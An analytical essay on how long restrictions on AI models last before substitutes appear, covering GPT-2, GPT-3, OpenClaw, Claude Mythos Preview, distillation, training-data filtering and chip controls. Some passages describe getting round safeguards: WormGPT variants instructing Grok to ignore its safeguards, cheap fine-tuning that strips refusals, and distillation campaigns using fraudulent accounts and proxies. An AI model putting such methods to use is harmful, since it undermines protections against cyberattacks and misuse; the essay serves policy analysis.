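In four well-known cases since 2019, a substitute for a restricted AI model became available between eight days before the restriction began and two years after. OpenAI withheld the weights of GPT-2 and later reviewed applications built on GPT-3 one by one. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped letting customers use flat-rate subscriptions to run the agent program OpenClaw and limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners. Neither company has published how many users moved elsewhere, so these cases are better evidence of how quickly substitutes appear than of how many people use them.

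### GPT-2 and its copy

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 14 February 2019, but published only a version with 124 million. The company worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others or mass-produce spam. It then released larger versions in stages while looking for signs of misuse. It published a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million on 20 August and the full model on 5 November.

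By the time OpenAI released the full model in November, anyone could download a replica. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, had collected web pages in the way OpenAI described and trained their own model with 1.5 billion parameters. They used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing and published the weights on 22 August. OpenAI's restriction was therefore effective for 189 days, or about six months, of the 264 days it was in place.

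Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, nearly published a copy of OpenAI's model first. He said in June that he would release his attempt, then decided against it after talking to OpenAI staff and others. His model turned out to be weaker than OpenAI's anyway. His decision to hold back made no difference once Gokaslan and Cohen published theirs, which is a small example of the unilateralist's curse.

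The staged release also left OpenAI with less and less to withhold. For the last eleven weeks, it held back only the full version of GPT-2, whose text people found only slightly more credible than that of the 774-million-parameter version already released. When researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the text's credibility, the full version scored 6.91 out of 10 and the smaller one 6.72.

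In November, OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The restraint probably wasn't the reason, because no wave of misuse followed the full release either. More likely, GPT-2 was too weak to be much use to anyone with bad intentions. Interconnects counts it among the earlier scares about open weights that "came and went". GPT-2 was also cheap to copy and could not work as an agent, so its six months are a poor guide to how long limits on a modern agent would hold.

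### GPT-3 and case-by-case review

OpenAI did not publish the weights of GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. In June 2020 it began selling access through an API, its first commercial product. It said that the API would help pay for its research, that few customers could run such a large model themselves, and that it could cut off anyone who misused the model. Customers joined a waiting list, and OpenAI reviewed each product they built with GPT-3 before they could offer it to the public. OpenAI was warier of programs that generated long, open-ended text or posted automatically than of tools in which a person checked each output. This was an early restraint on autonomy, although GPT-3 was hardly an agent. OpenAI dropped the waiting list in November 2021.

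The length of the binding period depends on what counts as a substitute:

- GPT-J, an open-weight model with six billion parameters, came out in June 2021, after 12 months. It was about as good as a GPT-3 version of similar size but far behind the full model. EleutherAI, a volunteer group that Leahy had helped to found, developed it.
- Jurassic-1, a closed model of GPT-3's size from the Israeli company AI21 Labs, came out in August 2021, after 14 months. Anyone could sign up to use it.
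- BLOOM, the first open-weight model of that size that anyone could download without asking permission and that an international group of researchers had built for general use, came out in July 2022, after 25 months.

For most customers, 14 months seems the fairest figure. Even BLOOM was of little use to a small company, because its weights took up 352 GB at 16 bits per parameter and needed at least five of the largest GPUs then on sale. By July 2022 OpenAI was also selling better versions of GPT-3, trained to follow instructions, so its access restrictions now applied to a more capable model.

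Most customers seem to have put up with the review. OpenAI reported in March 2021 that more than 300 applications were using GPT-3. Players of one of them, the text adventure game AI Dungeon, were less willing to accept restrictions. In April, OpenAI found that some players were writing sexual stories about children, and it pressed Latitude, the game's developer, to stop them. Latitude's new filter also blocked harmless stories, and players learned that staff might read their private ones. In June, former players launched a rival service, NovelAI, which ran on EleutherAI's open-weight models.

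People moved to NovelAI even though its models had at most six billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. The switching inequality predicts this for users who lose most of a product's value to a restraint. But nobody knows how many players left because of the filter itself, how many because it worked badly and how many because they wanted privacy.

### OpenClaw and the end of flat-rate agents

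OpenClaw is a free scaffold that keeps an agent running on a user's own computer, with a memory, tools and access to messaging apps. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 and joined OpenAI the following February. Many people ran it on Claude through a subscription, which cost the same however many tokens the agent used.

On 4 April 2026, Anthropic stopped letting Claude subscriptions cover use through third-party tools such as OpenClaw. Boris Cherny, the head of its coding agent Claude Code, cited capacity and said that subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools". The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) reported that an OpenClaw agent running all day could use tokens worth $1,000 to $5,000 at API prices, while the top subscription cost $200 a month.

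OpenClaw users could still use every Claude model they had used before by paying per token, either with an API key or through a new "extra usage" scheme. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave subscribers a credit worth one month's fee and offered full refunds. Cherny also contributed code that made OpenClaw cheaper to run through the API. The case tests how willing people are to switch when the price changes, but it does not test a safety limit, which would have blocked an ability however much the customer paid.

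The Next Web reports that some users' costs rose 10- to 50-fold. In the switching inequality, a price rise has the same effect as a restraint that removes an equal amount of value. In the earlier example, the closed agent was worth 100 and cost 20, the open one cost 5, and switching cost 20. If the closed agent's price rises by 40, to 60, the customer leaves once the open agent is worth more than 65. The threshold is the same if a restraint instead removes 40% of the closed agent's value.

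The switching cost for OpenClaw's users was also much lower than the 20 assumed in the example, because they could keep their scaffold, with its memory and tools, and change only the model. With a switching cost of zero, the example's threshold falls from 65 to 45.

Substitutes were available before the cut-off. On 27 March, the model-sharing site Hugging Face published *Liberate your OpenClaw* (2026), a page of instructions for subscribers whom Anthropic was about to cut off. It recommended using the open-weight model GLM-5 through a hosting company. Setting this up took one command and a menu choice. Users who didn't want a host could run a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on a computer with 32 GB of memory. Hugging Face earns money from hosted models, so it had an interest in users switching.

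Closed rivals also wanted these customers. The Decoder reports that OpenAI and several Chinese companies still supported OpenClaw, and that an OpenAI employee hinted the company would take the users Anthropic had turned away. But it was unclear whether OpenAI could keep its prices down if they all arrived at once.

Nobody has published figures on how many users moved. According to The Next Web, more than 135,000 OpenClaw agents were running at the time, but OpenClaw also worked with other models, so not all of them ran on Claude. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* reports only that some users were looking into models they could run themselves.

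The most detailed account comes from one analyst at the research firm Forrester, who describes in *OpenClaw Is Dead* facing a bill of $25 to $50 a day for a personal assistant. The computer with enough memory to run a large model had a waiting list of about five months, so the analyst instead sent the assistant's requests to Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 through OpenRouter. This cut the cost about 20-fold, but the analyst kept a Claude subscription for serious programming.

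One analyst's case can't show what happened across 135,000 agents. But switching only some tasks makes sense, because a personal assistant that sorts files and keeps a diary doesn't need the best model. Counting lost customers would miss most of the effect, since Anthropic kept this customer and lost only the assistant's work.

The cut-off may have had a side effect on safety, because Anthropic could no longer monitor an agent once it moved from Claude to a local Qwen model. A developer that raises prices to save capacity therefore also loses some oversight.

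### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but decided not to put it on general sale, citing the model's "large increase in capabilities". The main worry was hacking. Anthropic wanted to give the software industry time to prepare, according to Willison (2026) in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. About 50 organisations got the model through Project Glasswing, a scheme for finding and fixing flaws in important software.

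Anthropic widened access in steps. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. On 9 June, Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that Fable 5 was the new version of Mythos with cybersecurity tasks blocked, so Anthropic was still restricting hacking. By the end of 2026, any security team could apply for the less restricted version, Mythos 5.2, but Anthropic still vetted each applicant.

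The table shows what people without Anthropic's approval could get instead, and how long after 7 April they could get it.

| Substitute | Date | Days since 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (closed): close to an early version of Mythos Preview, with safeguards | 23 April | 16 |
| Fable 5 (closed): Mythos-class in general, with hacking blocked | 9 June | 63 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight): matches Mythos at finding bugs, by one account | 16 June | 70 |
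| Kimi K3 (open-weight): completes a simulated network attack once in ten runs | Weights due by 27 July | 111 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight): builds complete exploits | 14 August | 129 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open-weight): level with Mythos 5 on three new cyber ranges | 4 November | 211 |

The 16-day figure made headlines. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 completed AISI's 32-step network attack in two of ten runs, compared with three of ten for Mythos, and that the defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected. But Epoch AI later found that many early comparisons used an older version of Mythos Preview than the one Anthropic's partners received. On Epoch's cyber index, the partners' version was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, while GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

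OpenAI also copied much of Anthropic's restraint. It released GPT-5.5 to paying users with what it called its strongest safeguards to date, and reserved a more permissive version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for defenders it had vetted. But it was more generous than Anthropic. According to Dataconomy (2026), OpenAI had been offering an earlier cyber model to vetted users since mid-April, along with $10 million in API grants for security organisations.

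The restriction lasted longer for some people than for others. A company that wanted to check its own code for flaws had a reasonable alternative within about two weeks, while an attacker had to get past GPT-5.5's safeguards or wait for a comparable open-weight model. A restriction on misuse should work roughly this way, and giving a single duration for everyone would hide the difference.

The 70-day figure is least convincing when applied to attackers. SecureWorld's *Alert*, a trade-press article, said that GLM-5.2 had matched Mythos at finding bugs, but CAISI put GLM-5.2's cyber abilities at the level of Claude Opus 4.6, from February. Finding bugs is also a poor criterion, because Mythos Preview's clearest advance was in exploiting them. Epoch AI cites a security startup, AISLE, as saying that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate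 Mythos Preview. If finding bugs is the criterion, then restricting access to Mythos Preview never held attackers back.

Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 fell short of Mythos Preview in the tests described earlier. UK AISI / CAISI found that K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. K3.1 Pro is the first open-weight model with a result that clearly puts it at the level of the Mythos family in attacks on whole networks. Restricting access therefore held attackers back for about four months by the loosest reasonable criterion and seven by the strictest. Seven months seems the better estimate for an agent that can do everything Mythos Preview could.

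An open equivalent of Mythos Preview took seven months to appear, less time than the trends implied. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of other closed models, and open-weight models were another four to seven months behind those, it should have taken 11 to 14 months. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and K3.1 Pro's weights came out five months later. K3.1 Pro has about a third of the eight trillion parameters that Interconnects had guessed in April. However, these comparisons are based on cyber ranges, and K3.1 Pro may be further behind at finding and exploiting new flaws.

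Project Glasswing's partners used the time to find more than 10,000 serious flaws by the end of May. Epoch AI found that 21 large organisations recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. The project included up to $100 million in API credits, which probably explains part of this increase. An older model might also have found many of the flaws with that budget. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of networking software, and raised four false alarms.

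Anthropic said the bottleneck was no longer finding flaws but checking, disclosing and patching them. It expected hundreds of thousands of organisations to eventually need access to the best cyber tools, but only about 200 had it in June. Most defenders therefore spent the first months of the binding period without the restricted model and relied on other people's patches.

Nobody can yet tell how many attacks were prevented by restricting access. GPT-5.5's release had not led to a catastrophe, as some sceptics pointed out, but that model was weaker and had safeguards. The release of K3.1 Pro's weights is a better test, but they had been public for only a month at the start of December.

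### The nineteen-day suspension

Export controls created an accidental experiment by keeping Fable 5 from all its users from 12 June, three days after its launch, until 1 July. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies got Mythos 5 back about a week before Fable 5 returned.

The government feared that hostile users could get round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the demonstration it had seen involved simple flaws that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but if it was right, attackers could still use other models to find such flaws after the suspension, while all of Fable 5's ordinary users lost access to it.

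Many of those users probably went back to Opus 4.8, since Anthropic's other models stayed available. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on the fourth day of the suspension, and open-weight models' share of tokens on Vercel's gateway rose sharply between April and July. The gateway's monthly figures can't show how much of that rise came from the suspension, because a better open-weight model would have won customers anyway.

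### How much work has moved

A lot of work now runs on open-weight models, whatever made people choose them. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026. That was twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March, though OpenAI's volume had probably grown by August. OpenRouter handled about 23 trillion tokens a day in October across open and closed models.

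Token counts make the number of tasks look larger than it is. If all of Fireworks' traffic came from tasks like the earlier 200-turn example, at about 20 million tokens each, it would amount to two million tasks a day. But Fireworks also serves chatbots and other simple uses, and its total doesn't show how much of it came from agents.

Spending has shifted toward open-weight models much less than token use has. In Vercel's August data, open-weight models accounted for 56% of tokens but 14% of spending, so customers paid almost eight times as much for the average closed-model token as for the average open-weight one. Habit alone would not keep customers paying that much more for long.

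One reason is that a worker's time costs more than tokens. The Forrester analyst saved about $24 to $48 a day by moving the assistant to Kimi. If the analyst's time is worth $100 an hour, 14 to 29 minutes a day of extra checking and correcting would cancel out the saving. A diary assistant is unlikely to need that much extra checking, but a programming agent might. Agent Arena's results suggest people still find the best closed agents considerably more dependable.

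Subscriptions also remove much of the price difference between closed and open models. Anthropic's cut-off did not apply to Claude Code, which remained part of the flat-rate plans. The Next Web cites analysts who found that heavy users of these plans would have paid more than five times as much at API prices. If closed-model tokens cost eight times as much as open ones at API prices, a subscriber who gets the closed-model tokens for a fifth of that price pays less than twice as much as for open ones. Only people who use most of their allowance save this much, but they also have the most to gain from a cheaper model.

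The tools around a model also affect whether customers stay. Cloutier and colleagues say they prefer Fable 5 to Kimi K3 partly because Anthropic's tools are better. The OpenClaw cut-off gave customers another reason to stay, because it left Claude much cheaper to use in Anthropic's own scaffold than in any other. This helps a developer that wants to restrain agents, because customers who like its scaffold and pay a flat fee will accept more limits before they leave.

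### Where banned users go

The clearest response to a ban came from Zhipu, the developer now called Z.ai. After Anthropic tightened its regional rules in September 2025 to exclude Chinese-owned companies, Zhipu offered Claude users free tokens and help switching. It did not say how many accepted. Chinese customers already had good alternatives at home, so the ban probably inconvenienced them, left them with somewhat worse models, and gave Zhipu new business.

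There is much less evidence about what people do after developers ban them for misuse. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe predicts that criminals will run GLM-5.2 privately on eight H200 chips "in a warehouse somewhere" and sell access to one another, as they already do with malware. This is plausible, but it is a forecast made soon after GLM-5.2 came out.

Some attackers use open-weight models. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team described malware that used a Qwen model hosted by Hugging Face to write the commands it ran on infected computers. The team linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to a hacking group that works for Russian military intelligence. There is no sign that a developer of closed models had banned the group first. The malware also relied on Hugging Face, which could have cut off its access.

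Criminals use both open-weight and closed models. In 2023, a seller on a hacking forum offered WormGPT, a chatbot without safeguards that reportedly ran on GPT-J. In 2025, the security company Cato Networks examined newer products sold under that name and found that one was built on the open-weight model Mixtral, while another sent requests to xAI's closed model Grok with instructions to ignore its safeguards. A banned user can therefore switch to a closed rival with weaker protections as well as to an open-weight model.

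The lack of documented moves from closed models to open ones is weak evidence that such moves are rare. Most reports of AI misuse come from companies that monitor their own APIs, and these companies can't see what users do after they are banned. Someone who moves to an open model on a private server will be detected only if investigators later recover the software or the machine.

In September 2025, Anthropic found that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, with the model doing most of the work, and banned the group's accounts. Nobody has said publicly what the group did next. By June 2026, it could have downloaded GLM-5.2. AISI found that GLM-5.2 got as far through a simulated network attack as Claude Opus 4.5, which is newer than any model the group could have been using. By that measure, the ban denied the group an equally good agent for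 at most about nine months, and for less if it opened new accounts or found another closed model that would do the work.

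## What could make a restraint last longer

A closed developer's limit on its agents lasts longer if open-weight developers take longer to match the restricted ability, or if they leave it out of the models they publish. Removing dangerous material from training data has so far added a few weeks at most. A chip shortage could add about three months, and so could a decision by Chinese developers to stop publishing models. Nobody has measured how much time ending distillation would add.

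### Safeguards built into the weights

Most developers of open-weight models train them to refuse harmful requests. This teaches a model when to withhold an ability but leaves the ability in the weights. Someone who can train the model further only has to change when it refuses, which takes far less work than teaching it the subject. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, report that earlier safeguards of this kind failed within a few hundred steps (updates of the weights) of further training, and often within a few dozen. Even training on harmless text can weaken some of them, so a company that adapts a model to its own documents may remove a safeguard by accident.

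O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep knowledge of biological threats out of models from the start by filtering their training data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They left one model's training text unfiltered. For the others, software flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, which was about 8% of all documents in the main phase of training and 9% in a shorter final phase. A milder filter passed flagged documents from the final phase to a small classifier and kept those classified as harmless. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

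They then tested the models on background knowledge related to biological weapons. The public test they started from was easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, so they removed questions that other models could guess from the answers alone. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately, but did about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as the best earlier safeguards had.

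That is still not much protection against someone with money. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that undoing the filter would take less than $100 of computing, provided the attacker already has suitable text. Their own experiments, on models that learn from protein sequences instead of language, gave a similar figure. They left viral proteins out of the training data and later trained the models on them. Models of every size regained the lost performance, and the largest, with three billion parameters, needed only about $80 of GPU time.

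O'Brien and colleagues concede that the computing is cheap but argue that the text is the real obstacle. The biology test, its accompanying documents and similar sets cost over $200,000 to make, and dangerous material would be harder to assemble. This argument is reasonable for biology but weaker for hacking, where a model can practise on software and get immediate feedback on whether an attack worked. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, doubt even the biology result. They attribute much of the measured resistance to the mathematical form of the published weights rather than to the missing knowledge.

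Newer methods may hold up better. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained a model to be worse at medical text while it learned everything else, rather than only withholding that text. At one billion parameters, this model needed over 20 times as much medical text to match an unfiltered model as a model that had only been filtered. If the same factor applied to the biology filter, the computing cost would rise from under $100 to under $2,000, which would put off a curious student but not a criminal group.

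### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot has tried filtering on a model about 400 times larger. It targeted hacking, the ability that closed developers restrict most openly. *Kimi K3.1 Pro: Near the Frontier* (Maier, 2026) summarises the company's account. The model's skill at exploiting software flaws rose steadily as training continued, which Moonshot traced to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both for the open release and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

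Moonshot then ran its own test, in which a model has three attempts to take control of a program with a recently disclosed flaw. The released model solved 81% of the tasks, a version without the filter solved 90.5%, and the older Kimi K3 solved 33.3%. The extra training therefore added 57 percentage points, and the filter removed 9.5 of them, or a sixth of the gain. The weights of K3 and K3.1 Pro came out 100 days apart. If the skill grew evenly over that time, the filter set it back by 17 days. The setback is 27 days if the gain is measured in log-odds instead of percentage points.

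Even that may overstate the filter's effect. Constantin reports a fourth score from the same test, 85.7% for DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash. All four scores fit a test with just 21 tasks, of which the models would have solved 17, 19, 7 and 18. If the test is that small, the filter lowered K3.1 Pro's score by two tasks, a difference that chance could easily produce. And on Moonshot's own figures, anyone who wanted the missing skill could have downloaded V4.1-Flash, which was slightly better at hacking.

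According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Maier adds that the company considers K3.1 Pro weaker in cyber capability than closed models that had been public for at least three months. This amounts to a restraint on open weights that loosens whenever closed developers release something better, so it doesn't keep any particular ability from the public for long. Even with this restraint, K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's new cyber ranges.

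The experiment is still useful because few developers publish a comparison with and without a safeguard. It suggests that much of a model's hacking skill comes from being good at programming. A developer that wanted to remove more of the hacking skill would probably have to remove some programming skill too.

### Why autonomy is hard to filter out

Filtering training data works best on precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works poorly on propensities, such as a tendency to be rude or to go along with harmful requests, because a model can pick these up from almost any text. Autonomy looks more like a propensity than a body of facts. An agent that works for a whole day has to plan, check its results, notice when a command fails and try something else. It learns these habits from ordinary code and from practice at many kinds of work,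 so no list of forbidden terms would find them. Customers want the agent because of these habits, and a developer that managed to remove them would have little left to offer.

Missing facts also matter less to an agent, because its scaffold can supply them. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it and did well. Adding a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of a subject stopped them from using the passage, but none of the defences held when passages were combined with further training. An agent with a search tool can look things up constantly. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with the same tool could find the information without the model, so the model would add little danger, but this is less reassuring when the agent also carries out the attack.

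A developer could instead withhold some of a model's abilities when publishing it. Maiwald and colleagues describe a training technique that confines risky knowledge to a small part of the weights, so that the developer can publish the model without that part and offer the full model to vetted users. The nearest equivalent for autonomy would be to publish a model from before its agent training and sell the finished agent through an API. But other companies could then do the agent training themselves. K3.1 Pro, which is K3 with more training, arrived about three months after K3, so a rival with enough computing power might not need long.

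### Distillation

Companies with less computing power than the leaders can catch up by training their models on the outputs of the leaders' models, which is called distillation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists this as one of three ways to keep pace, along with copying the leaders' methods and inventing better ones. Only inventing better methods could put a follower ahead. Copying and distillation can narrow the gap, but only if they help followers more than leaders, who also distil their own models. If distillation helps followers more, stopping them from distilling the leaders' models would make limits imposed through an API last longer.

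Closed developers' accusations of distillation became much more specific in 2026. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 670 per account. If each turn of an agent's loop counts as an exchange, three or four long agent tasks would use that many, so a simple cap on each account's use would hardly slow such a campaign.

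In September, a joint advisory by three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), accused six Chinese companies of model distillation, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the three Anthropic had named. The companies allegedly got round API restrictions by spreading requests over several cloud providers and resellers that hide who is sending them, using a grey market of proxies to get past regional bans, and sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers. According to the advisory, software moved the requests to another route when one closed. Anthropic separately attributed campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). At the end of the month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

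The accusers are competitors of these companies or the government of a rival country, but they give enough detail to make large-scale distillation very likely. It is less clear how much of the followers' progress distillation explains. The agencies call it the core of the companies' strategy and say it makes development significantly faster, but they don't say by how many months. EconoTimes notes that the disclosures don't quantify its role.

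The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, a science adviser to the US government, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Because of the June suspension, Moonshot had at most 19 days of public access to Fable 5 before it unveiled K3 on 17 July. Moonshot could have used that time to improve a nearly finished model, but Fable 5 can't be the source of most of K3's ability. Older Claude models could have contributed much more.

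People who train models mostly think distillation helps at an early stage. Lambert's *How distillation is used today* places it mainly after the basic training on text, when examples of a stronger model's reasoning prepare a new model for reinforcement learning. Anthropic had also linked some of the exchanges to reinforcement learning itself, but Lambert considers those samples too few to have had much effect. Beren's *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) agrees that the big gains come from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils, and says it does so because paying human experts is slow and expensive. Chinese companies could find such experts at home. On this view, an effective block would raise their costs and delay them somewhat, but not stop them.

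The volume of data is consistent with this. If an exchange averages 2,000 tokens, which is a guess, the 16 million exchanges came to 32 billion tokens. O'Brien and colleagues used 17 times as much text to train a small research model. Thirty-two billion tokens can't replace basic training, but they are plenty for teaching a model how to reason through a problem or use tools.

A comparison with American open-weight developers gives a very rough upper limit on the time distillation saves. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* argues that every advance in closed models gives Chinese laboratories a new model to learn from, while Western developers must reproduce the advance independently or wait to learn from Chinese models. At release, Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind the closed frontier and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. If Amazon used no rival's outputs and the companies were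 otherwise equal, distillation would save up to 111 days. But Amazon has far more computing power, and Moonshot has released several large models of this kind before. The comparison mainly shows that a company accused of distillation can be well ahead of one that isn't, which is some support for Sequoia's argument.

Other evidence points to a smaller effect. Closed developers banned accounts, checked identities and added classifiers against distillation during 2026, yet AISI found that the lag in cyber abilities stayed broadly the same between July and December. Either these defences didn't stop much distillation, or losing it didn't matter much. In mid-2026, Lambert predicted in Interconnects that changes to distillation, for instance through regulation, would not determine the balance between open and closed models. An earlier Interconnects essay, *How much does distillation really matter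 for Chinese LLMs?*, argues that much of the daily work of improving any model now consists of producing and scaling up synthetic data. A company that is good at this can do some of it with its own models.

Distillation may also distort the measured lag. The White House said in a memorandum of 23 April that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" but look comparable on some benchmarks (quoted in Lebovic, 2026, *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*). If so, ending distillation would lengthen the lag on benchmarks more than in practical use. Lebovic thinks the claim had been true a few months earlier but no longer held consistently, and cites the hacking abilities of the open-weight GLM-5.1.

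Distillation lets followers copy only the behaviour that appears in a closed model's outputs. A developer that stops its agents after a few hours denies its rivals examples of an agent working for a week, just as a block on hacking denies them examples of hacking. A restraint on autonomy may therefore delay the open-weight models that would make it ineffective. This delay would shrink as followers rely more on reinforcement learning, because their models then learn from their own long attempts.

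### Chips and computing power

Limits on chips slow every method of catching up, including distillation, because a developer still has to train on the data it collects. On 19 November 2026, the US began requiring licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese laboratories had used such centres abroad for access to Nvidia chips they couldn't import. The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

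The saw-tooth formula gives the average lag as L + T/2, where L is the lag on release day and T is the time between leading open-weight releases. L was about two months for K3.1 Pro. With that L, if T rose from six months to twelve, the average lag would rise from five months to eight. The forward-looking lag would also rise by three months.

The true effect could be larger or smaller. A developer with fewer chips will probably also be further behind on release day, so L would grow too. Under the earlier diffusion formula, a follower that loses half its budget reaches a given ability one cost-halving period later, which was six and a half months for image recognition. But T depends on every open-weight developer, and a release by DeepSeek or Amazon between two of Moonshot's would shorten the wait. The estimate of a year also comes from people at or close to a company that would like the rule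 relaxed.

A rule may also cut off less computing power than intended. Constantin reports that in July the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. According to The Decoder, Kratsios alleged that these were GB300s, which are among Nvidia's most powerful products. If the accusations are right, earlier controls failed to keep these chips from Moonshot. The company has also tested K3 on chips from other makers.

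Moonshot had too little computing power even before the new rule. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that the company stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled K3 because it couldn't serve them all. Ten days after the unveiling, it was due to publish the weights, which let other companies run the model on their own machines. A chip shortage can therefore slow the training of open-weight models but also give their developers a reason to keep publishing, since they can't sell all the access people want.

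China has proposed its own controls. AsiaOne's report on K3.1 Pro describes draft rules from October 2026 that would ban the export of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that use AI to find software flaws. The stated reasons include danger to critical infrastructure and core government systems. Another AsiaOne article, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), reports that the draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licences for other open-source exports.

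The exemption means the rules wouldn't apply to K3.1 Pro or GLM-5.3, whose weights anyone can already download. A future model isn't public yet, so its developer would presumably need one of the simplified licences if the model counted as restricted technology. Officials could then approve nearly everything or hold back the models that are best at hacking. Even in its lenient form, the draft would let Beijing delay open releases in a way that Washington can't. Moonshot announced its removal of hacking data only a week after the draft appeared. It had to train the model without that data, so it must have begun the work earlier, and the draft can't have been the original reason unless the company knew of it in advance.

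### Whether developers keep publishing

A restraint would last longer if the best open-weight developers kept their next models closed, and the figures in Raschka's series allow an estimate of how much longer. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. If Moonshot had kept K3.1 Pro closed, the lag would have been at most 177 days, because people could download Ergo, and it would still have been 177 days if no Chinese developer had released an open-weight model. Chinese open-weight models therefore shortened the lag by about three months that day, at least on this index. But Ergo was only two days old, and a week earlier the American models were further behind.

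Lack of money is the most likely reason for laboratories to stop publishing weights. In mid-2026, Lambert expected Chinese open-weight laboratories to have trouble raising funds, possibly before the end of the year, and expected this to affect their models three to nine months later. In Vercel's August data, open-weight models handled over half of the tokens but accounted for only 14% of the spending, part of which went to hosts. Moonshot has already tightened its terms. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that the weights arrived on time but with a restrictive licence. Such terms may bring in money from large hosts without ending publication, but they don't stop people who ignore licences from using the weights to get around a restraint.

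Some large American companies already keep their best models closed and release the weights of weaker ones. FutureSearch, a forecasting service, notes that Meta has kept Muse Spark 1.1 proprietary, although it once championed open weights, and that OpenAI deliberately made its open-weight gpt-oss-120b far weaker than frontier models. Releasing a weaker model does little to shorten a restraint when the model offers nothing that people couldn't already download.

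Other developers are moving towards open weights. Mozilla reported in September that a major US laboratory had returned to them within the previous six weeks. Ergo followed in December. Lambert expects American open models to slowly regain ground in adoption from early 2027, and cites Google's Gemma 4, Nvidia's Nemotron and models from a smaller company, Arcee AI, as early signs. Lambert also expects governments and other institutions to pay for open models because they don't want to depend on a few private companies. If they do, a funding crisis in China might delay the next leading open-weight model instead of preventing it.

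A government could also ban the publication of open weights. According to Mozilla, Washington debated such a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. People at closed companies have strongly urged caution. Scientific American quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who argued that a world dominated by open-weight models could end in "full AI communism". OpenAI would gain customers if fewer good models were free to download.

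Lambert considers bans on open models impossible to implement. Training a model close to the frontier costs little compared with serving it to millions of people, so if the US banned open models above some level of computing power, another country would train and release one, and Americans would end up using it with less oversight. The December numbers support the first part of this argument. A ban on American open-weight releases would have removed Ergo but not K3.1 Pro, so the lag would have stayed the same.

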